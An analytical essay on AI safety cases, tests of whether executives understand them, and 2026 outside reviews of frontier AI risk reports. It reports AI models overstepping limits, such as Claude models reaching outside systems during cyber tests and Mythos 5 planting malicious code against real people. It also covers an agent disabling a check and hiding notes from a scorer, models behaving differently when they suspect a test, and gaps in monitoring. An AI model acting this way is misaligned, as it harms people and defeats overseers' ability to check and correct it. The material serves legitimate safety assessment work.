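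A systematic method can help find missing hazards. In one common method, engineers ask what would happen if each output of a system were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding questions for AI, such as what would happen if the output were a lie. Other researchers used a method that also covers the people and institutions around the machine, and found unrecognised hazards in two AI systems, one for monitoring prescriptions and one for recognising faces in criminal justice.

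AI reviewers can also suggest hazards, and may well be better than people at working through thousands of combinations. But no method can show that its own list of hazards is complete, and somebody still has to tell serious hazards from fanciful ones. An AI system might eventually do this better than anyone at the laboratory. The executive would then rely on the AI system's understanding and, as with a human expert, would need defensible grounds for trusting it.

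The Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, in 1996, shows why evidence from one setting may not justify confidence in another. Its engineers reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket followed a different flight path and built up horizontal speed faster. A number became too large for the space the program allowed for it, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

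Repeating the tests in the new setting can replace much of the judgement, and a simulation of Ariane 5's flight path could have revealed the fault. This works if the tests are easy to run and the fault appears often. If the fault appears once in a million tasks, the laboratory has to rely partly on old results, and someone must decide which differences between the old and new settings matter. A monitor could flag tasks that look different from the test tasks, but it may not measure the difference that matters, which for the fishing-boat winches was the weather.

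An organisation can more easily manage surprises from a system it doesn't understand if it can stop using that system. Suppose the agent switches off a check in its third month. The laboratory could withdraw the agent or go back to an earlier model without knowing why this happened. It could also retrain the agent and repeat every test. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which fixing faults as they appear significantly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating.

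Without an explanation, though, the laboratory would not know whether retraining had removed the cause or only the behaviour that exposed it. Nor would it know how many of the other 399 claims relied on the same mistake. Bloomfield borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on novice programmers who used AI. It means that people gain working software faster than they gain the knowledge to correct and maintain it. A laboratory might discover such a gap in its knowledge only when it depended on the agent too heavily to switch it off.

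Answering for a decision includes accepting its consequences, which doesn't require understanding the decision. The Code of Hammurabi, written nearly 4,000 years ago, prescribed death for a builder whose badly made house collapsed and killed its owner, regardless of what the builder had understood about the walls. A modern law could likewise make the laboratory pay for any harm, and an insurer could cover the cost. This would give both a reason to be careful, but the people affected would not learn from it why anyone had thought the risk acceptable.

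To explain that, the executive would need to understand the decision, but not every mechanism inside the agent. Barrett and colleagues separate gaps in understanding that could change a decision from those that could not. The executive may need to know only the scoring program's tested accuracy, not how it works. But if approval depends on the assumption that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, the executive has to understand that assumption, have good grounds for relying on someone who does, or refuse approval. Someone else can draft the justification, but the executive has to defend it when a regulator asks a question the draft didn't anticipate.

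## Testing whether a decision-maker understands the case

If the executive has to defend the decision to a regulator, the laboratory needs to check beforehand whether they can do so. A signature is poor evidence of that, as the Nimrod case showed. In April 2026 Bloomfield proposed that organisations assess understanding directly and record it in two documents. The Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision, and the Personal Understanding Statement records how much of it the decision-maker grasps. Barrett and colleagues, including Bloomfield, worked out the details and published two trials in August.

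### The Understanding Basis

An engineer who knows the system writes the Understanding Basis by extending a safety case built with Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter method of argument. The engineer has to show four things:

- **Internal coherence:** the argument follows logically and survives attempts to defeat it, and the remaining doubts are small enough for this decision.
- **Ties to evidence:** the evidence is trustworthy and bears on the claim it supports.
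- **Acceptable simplifications:** each model or idealisation is true enough for this decision.
- **External coherence:** the case agrees with what people in related fields know, or the engineer can explain why it differs.

A laboratory might treat its agent as a dishonest employee, although the agent is not an employee and may not be dishonest. This simplification helps the safety team see which permissions are dangerous. It becomes too inaccurate where speed matters, because the agent could make a thousand changes in the time a supervisor takes to read one, which no employee could do.

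A case can also be coherent because its authors left out awkward facts. Barrett and colleagues suggest questions to catch this, such as whether the case holds together only because it draws the system's boundary narrowly, and whether it includes the views of experts who disagree. If the laboratory's case covered the agent but not the overworked engineers who review its changes, it would look tidier than the real arrangement.

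### The Personal Understanding Statement

In the Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision, and supports the claim with evidence about four objects:

1. the safety justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence;
2. the system and the environment in which it will operate;
3. the decision, including its purpose and the consequences of getting it wrong;
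4. the choice of this decision over the alternatives.

The executive could understand the first three and still be answering the wrong question. For example, the laboratory may be asking whether the agent is safe to work on the pipeline when it could instead have the agent propose changes for engineers to apply. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat the choice of decision as a precondition for the other three.

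For each object, the decision-maker has to demonstrate all five of the abilities described earlier. These tests come from the trial at a fictional robot company:

| Ability | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | With the safety case closed, work out how the agent's permissions could lead to each kind of harm | The result matches the case, and the decision-maker can defend anything extra |
| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague without notes, then take 15 minutes of questions | The colleague can correctly restate the hazards and controls |
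| Predict | Say what would happen after each of six changes that an expert has kept secret, such as halving the number of human overseers | At least five answers are correct or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Find the errors an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are | The decision-maker finds and explains all of them |
| Revise | Suppose a key measurement is unreliable, then say which claims lose support and what the smallest repair would be | The answer follows the Assurance 2.0 rules on confidence |

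Bloomfield also suggests asking reviewers to defend the case without automated help, to see whether they understood it or depended on the tool. Another of his tests is to give them AI output that is plausible but logically flawed. For example, the laboratory's examiner could hand the executive an AI-written summary concluding that the agent is safe in the real pipeline because it passed a million tests. An executive who understood the case would ask how closely the tests resemble the pipeline.

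### A register of gaps

The decision-maker marks each part of the Statement as either direct grasp or warranted deference, and gives a written reason for each deference.

The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they do not understand. Each entry records how well they grasp the item and, separately, whether the decision depends on grasping it. If it does not, they note the gap and move on. If it does, they have to close the gap, defer to someone for stated reasons, or not decide. The executive's register might include these entries:

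| Item | Executive's grasp | Does the decision depend on grasping it? | What the executive does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the scoring program calculates a score | Its role only | No, only its measured accuracy matters | Records the gap |
| How the network settings keep the agent off the internet | Its role only | Yes | Defers to the network engineer, who explained the settings to the assessor and let an outside team attack them |
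| Whether the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it | Partial | Yes | Finds nobody who can explain it, so limits the agent's permissions or refuses approval |

It is difficult for the executive to judge whether something they do not understand matters. The first entry looks harmless, but the scoring program in the earlier example ignored comments in the code, where the agent left notes for itself. An executive who knew only the program's accuracy would have missed this. So when an executive judges that an item doesn't matter, someone who understands the item should check that judgement.

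Barrett and colleagues also ask decision-makers to record any unease about the case. If investigation doesn't resolve the unease, it becomes a defeater. One participant in their trial was wary because the argument seemed so complete, and noted that a well-constructed case can make readers feel they understand it before they do.

### The robot company

The first trial concerned RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share workspaces with people. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the engineers and the decision-maker. RobotCorp's chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5, so the team began with the Google DeepMind safety case mentioned earlier, an argument that the model could not covertly cause severe harm.

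That argument did not carry over to RobotCorp because it relied on oversight inside Google, which customers do not receive with the model. The team also assumed that the argument's threshold for severe harm was more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team restricted the agent to product code, then added physical limits on the robots and checks on code before it entered the product. They had no evidence yet that these controls would work, so they also changed the decision. RobotCorp would now decide whether to pay for developing the controls, and would consider deployment later. Barrett and colleagues consider their main finding to be that trying to justify their understanding led the team to change both the system and the decision.

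The team also found problems through the individual checks. They examined four simplifications in the original argument and accepted none as true enough, including one that equated an AI agent's ability to hide its actions with a person's. When they compared their case with British government guidance on insider threats, they noticed they had ignored the possibility that the agent could influence staff or help a malicious outsider.

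Each member then drafted part of a Statement, covering one of the four objects. Drafting made them admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the Understanding Basis. The case's target was a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months, and one member recorded that they did not understand at all where that figure came from. Nobody had derived it, so the register had revealed a gap in the case as well as in that member's knowledge.

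The team planned 34 tests of understanding, left one blank, and ran none. The trial therefore cannot show whether the tests distinguish people who understand a case from people who don't. No second team reviewed the same case without the method, and four attentive people might have found many of the same problems in 12 weeks anyway.

### The argument about superintelligence

The second trial used *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with current techniques would lead to human extinction. Barrett and colleagues broke the argument into four claims: that superintelligence can be built, that it would not share human aims, that it would overcome human control, and that nobody could undo the first fatal failure. The decision was whether heads of government should sign a treaty to stop the development of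 superintelligence.

The questions about the choice of decision were useful here because they showed that the book's framing leaves out catastrophes caused by less capable AI and steps that one country could take alone. Evidence was a greater problem. Nobody can test a system that does not exist, so the argument has to rely on theories and analogies. Deference is also harder to justify when nobody has experience with the system. The team ran out of time to write a Statement.

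They accepted all four simplifications they listed for this argument, including that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful behaviour) should be modelled as seeking power. They marked only one, about capability growing with computing power and data, as open to a possible defeater. At RobotCorp, they had rejected all four simplifications about a model that people could test. Whether a simplification is "true enough" evidently depends a good deal on who is judging, and the method needs a stricter way to decide.

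### Evidence from other tests of competence

The closest experiment is Sankaranarayanan (2026), *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, from which Bloomfield took the term "epistemic debt". In it, 78 novice programmers built a course-scheduling program. One group worked without AI, another used it freely, and a third had to explain why each block of AI-written code worked before they could add it. A second AI model graded the explanations. The programs from the two AI groups worked about equally well. Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away, put a fault into each participant's program and gave them 30 minutes to repair it.

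| Group of 26 | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|
| No AI | 18 |
| Free use of AI | 6 |
| AI with required explanations | 16 |

Having to explain the code seems to have helped a great deal, although Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that slowing people down may have had some effect by itself. Explanation is also a limited test, since ten of the 26 people in the third group gave explanations good enough to pass and still could not repair their own programs.

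To become a nuclear reactor operator in the United States, an applicant must score at least 80 percent on a 75-question written exam and pass an operating test, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Examination Schedule and Results*. The operating test includes a walk through the plant and a demonstration in its simulator (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2024). NRC rules require applicants to perform the actions and show that they understand them.

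This model doesn't fit the laboratory well. A reactor follows well-understood physics, so examiners know how the plant should respond, but nobody has a comparable simulator for the agent. The RobotCorp team planned a partial substitute. Before seeing each result from people attacking the system, the decision-maker writes down a prediction and a confidence level. The results can show that the decision-maker was wrong about the agent itself, whereas asking which claims would weaken tests only knowledge of the case.

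Doctors' licensing examinations provide some evidence that test results are related to later performance. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, studied 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 percent lower odds that a doctor's patient would die in hospital, after adjusting for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals. The study came from the organisation that holds the examination data, and it does not show that higher scores caused the lower mortality. In Britain, poor results in two postgraduate examinations predicted later sanctions against doctors, according to *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*. These examinations cover knowledge that doctors use every day, whereas a test of an executive's understanding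 of one safety case would be narrower. Nobody has shown that executives who pass such a test make safer decisions.

### Paperwork, fluency and deference

Bloomfield worries that automation will merely industrialise "persuasive paperwork", and the Statement could become another example of it. An AI system could draft a convincing Statement, including its register, and the executive could sign it without learning anything. In some of RobotCorp's planned tests, the decision-maker writes a short answer and then grades it, so those tests would not prevent this. A live test with an outside examiner would be much harder to fake, but it would take more time, and a laboratory that replaces its agent every few months would have to repeat much of it.

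Live tests may reward people who speak well. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of examinations for medical specialists, warns that first impressions can dominate an oral examination and that one good quality can influence how an examiner judges the rest. According to *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, examiners also find it harder to tell poor candidates from average ones than to identify excellent ones. This is a problem for a test meant to stop people who do not understand enough.

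Fixed questions, trained examiners and longer tests all make oral exams more reliable. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviews 102 studies in medical education. It reports that agreement between examiners rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after training or standardisation, where 1 is perfect agreement, and that reliable scores took roughly six to ten cases or examiners. RobotCorp's prediction test, with six questions and a pass mark of five, is at the short end of that range. Someone able to answer only half of such questions would pass 11 percent of the time, and someone able to answer 80 percent would fail 34 percent of the time.

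The laboratory could make fluency less of an advantage by relying mainly on planted errors and recorded predictions, for which an expert sets the answers in advance. It would need new questions each time, because an executive coached by the safety team might have learned only the expected replies.

Deference is the hardest of these problems. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They leave open how the chief executive could show that such a chain is justified, and they set no limit on how much of a case a decision-maker may defer on. An executive could fill in the whole Statement by deferring and understand almost none of the case.

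One remedy would be to trace each important deference to the last person in the chain and give that person the tests of understanding. The chain for the network settings ends with an engineer who can explain them. The specialist at the end of the chain for the agent's behaviour outside tests knows the test results but not why the model produced them. Warranted deference requires someone who understands, so relying on a clean test record that nobody can explain would not qualify. The colleague who favours approval would have to argue for another kind of entry in the Statement, for trust in a reliable process, and specify how good the record must be before an executive may rely on it.

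## How frontier AI risk reports are reviewed in 2026

Frontier AI companies already make decisions like the one facing the laboratory's executive, and they publish some of their reasons. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report covers all of a company's models at a given date and gives the company's argument about how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the commentator Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company plans a risk report every three to six months but promises only to "work towards" comprehensive public review by outsiders.

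### The documents and their readers

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report runs to at least 102 pages, and its August report to 186. At five minutes a page, one person could read the August report in about two working days, so it is not too long to review. It is still difficult to read, and Mowshowitz apologises in advance for any errors of interpretation in the detailed critique *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In November, Anthropic wrote the alignment risk section of its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 as a set of changes since the last assessment (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so readers also need the earlier document.

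Anthropic removes some text from the public versions of its risk reports to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets. For its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the removed text to its internal Stress-Testing Team and other technical employees, and promised it to some outside reviewers. It planned to ask all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, appears most often as the outside reviewer. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR staff read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. They then reviewed one section of the February risk report. The August report contains a review by one of Anthropic's own models, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

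| Report | Reviewer | Time | Material the reviewer had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | METR | A month at most | The unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| February risk report, section on automated research | METR | Seven weeks | The same material, plus a private supplement on the evidence |
| August risk report | Claude Mythos 5 | 24 minutes | Anthropic's internal Slack channels, documents and code |

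Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz.

Google DeepMind's argument about covert harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, described earlier, received about four person-months of outside review. METR (2026) also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, although testing a model is different from reviewing a company's argument about it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, it had left out no confidential information important to its conclusions, which helps readers who cannot see the private material.

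### METR's review of a 16-person survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what a careful outside review can achieve. Anthropic had argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Claude model was at all likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, and argued that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers.

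Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write any percentage.

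Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, no one would have corrected their answers. One of the five never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

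METR checked different parts of the argument in different ways:

| Part of the argument | What METR did |
|---|---|
| The survey result | Worked through the questions and Anthropic's account of the answers, and corrected the count |
| The conversations with the five employees | Relied on Anthropic's summaries |
| Monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research | Compared the published summary with information Anthropic sent |
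| The model's abilities | Used its own tests and the model's record in public use |
| AI research as an early warning for other fields | Did not investigate deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons |
| Anthropic's decision to keep some evidence private | Did not review it |

METR describes no sampling of transcripts, and its most important objection did not require any. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for now. METR replied that AI could run all the experiments while people still chose the direction, and that this might speed up progress enough to be dangerous. To find this undercutting defeater, a reviewer had to understand what the claim about automation was meant to support.

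METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Its own tests persuaded it, as did months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. That public record is a reason for confidence that doesn't require understanding the model, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

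The review had less effect than its criticisms might suggest. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey and to add the word "modest" before "improvements". It prepared a second version of its review that assumed these changes, and still found the evidence inadequate. METR (2026) published both versions on 8 May, two months after starting work. Neither covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then.

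Anthropic could also have redacted sensitive information or stopped METR from publishing, but it did neither. METR wants future arrangements to allow only redactions. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish may still soften criticism in advance, though METR's verdict on the survey shows little sign of that.

The shortage of good tests continued after the review. In August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased system, than in its earlier assessments. The company's most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

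### AI systems that read for the reviewers

People read very little of the evidence behind these reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, a software setting switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, and kept the conversations out of the company's review systems. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

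Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message these people had sent. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading a sample of the unflagged conversations, so confidence that they were harmless depends mainly on how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous one.

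This gap also shows that reviewing a document can miss risks the document leaves out. Anthropic's February report did not cover the contractor platforms as a source of risk. METR had not reviewed the biological weapons sections, but even a reader who checked every sentence in them could have missed the platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

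A larger search followed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three of the incidents. The AI agent doing the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff noticed these, and so found the fourth incident, in August while collecting transcripts to send to METR for outside review.

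Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 440 working years to read the flagged transcripts and about 23,000 to read the full set. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is reassuring but not very precise, since a search that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

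Detection was also slow. Rep. Casar's office complained in a congressional letter that the earliest incident Anthropic had reported by then, from April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident dated from January, so it went undetected for about seven months.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (those with aims their developers did not intend) from very low to low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. According to The Next Web, the company added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". In effect, Anthropic trusted its written argument a little less than the argument alone would justify, which seems sensible after several surprises.

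Claude's own review of the August report began by acknowledging that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but described part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that some test material had leaked into training data, and that Anthropic had removed a whole incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms, called them fair, and said that with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail.

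In 2025, Anthropic published its pilot report alongside reviews by its own staff and by METR without resolving all the disagreements, because it did not want to delay release. Barrett and colleagues warn that such time pressure, together with AI-generated text, means that a system card or safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. AI also helps some outside reviewers. Mowshowitz, for example, credits Claude Opus with correcting one of his judgements while he edited his critique of Anthropic's report. But an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the company, as explained in the discussion of AI reviewers.

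### Models that suspect a test

A person could read every word of a transcript and still learn little about how a model behaves in ordinary use, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

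A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to identify when the thought did affect behavior by examining the model's internal activity for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more linked the awareness to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

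cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap. If awareness makes a model more careful, the tests make it look safer than it is. If awareness only makes the model add a remark about being tested, the results may be nearly as informative as before. An assessor who knows only the 43 percent cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

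Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. During a British government test in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by planting malicious code in software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

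A reviewer who read only the model's reasoning might excuse the attack as an honest mistake about a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies.

Suppose the fictional laboratory's agent showed signs of suspecting a test in 96 percent of the million transcripts, leaving 40,000 in which it showed none. If all 40,000 were clean, an assessor who treated them as a random sample of ordinary work could use the rule of three to put the rate of bad behaviour below about one in 13,000, compared with three in a million for the full set. That bound may still be too optimistic, because the agent could suspect a test without writing it down, and the tasks that arouse no suspicion may be unusually simple.

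More reading would not solve this. The laboratory could try to make its tests look more like real work, or give the agent the same tasks with and without clues that they are tests and compare its behaviour. It could also examine what the agent does in real use, where the stakes are higher and the misbehaviour may already have done harm.

### The dispute over AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues object to how AI developers and researchers have adopted the safety case. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and revise it until the system goes out of service. AI developers tend to build a model first, then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design. Tests such as firing birds into an engine are only one step in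 showing that those decisions worked.

Feakins and colleagues argue that leaving out work on hazards throughout a system's life undermines the main reason for using safety cases in AI, which is that they have helped in other industries. They also found a published AI example that supports the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Other AI safety cases consider only harms above a threshold such as billions of dollars, which leaves it unclear when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard that somebody must manage.

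Their alternative sets out controls for each stage. For biological weapons, a developer might first consider what dangerous information the training data contains, then train the model to refuse harmful requests, and then add further safeguards. A named risk owner would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case would record these decisions as the team made them.

The criticism applies quite well to Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 and automated research, since the claim rested on what a finished model could not do. It applies less well to some of the company's later practice. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 and tried it in a few better-controlled settings before employees could use it widely. Mowshowitz welcomes this, but notes that the review was much shorter than usual and that most or all of its evidence would come from earlier versions of the model.

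An engine designer can calculate how thickening a blade will change its strength, but nobody can calculate in the same way how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues accept that the mathematical methods of safety engineering will probably struggle with such systems. Developers therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model, but this does not justify leaving out of their safety arguments the hazards they considered and the choices they made during training, which they can record without being able to predict the effects exactly.

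Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agrees with Leveson that having to argue for safety distorts the writers' judgement. He also doubts that companies could produce strong safety cases for very powerful AI if it arrived within about four years, or that they would slow down voluntarily if they couldn't. He would rather they collected and published evidence of risk.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is built from evidence about risk, so Greenblatt's complaint applies to cases that people write merely to confirm a decision. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote an influential early paper on AI safety cases, says that thinking about them improved his understanding and led him to consider faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. For now, though, he thinks publishing full safety cases is more work than it is worth, and he prefers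 risk reports.

Anthropic's choice of a risk report follows the same preference, but calling a document a risk report does not remove the bias that worries Greenblatt. METR found that the key table in the employee survey, which was part of a risk report, was labelled as a list of capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. This label could have nudged respondents towards the reassuring answer.

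### What the law requires

So far, American state laws have mainly required developers to publish their plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit serious risks. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, but publication alone does not give them access to the evidence behind a risk report.

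Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits will add most to the current voluntary reviews if auditors can examine original records instead of summaries and developers cannot veto the results. Even then, an annual audit could describe a model that the developer has already replaced several times. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 through Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2.
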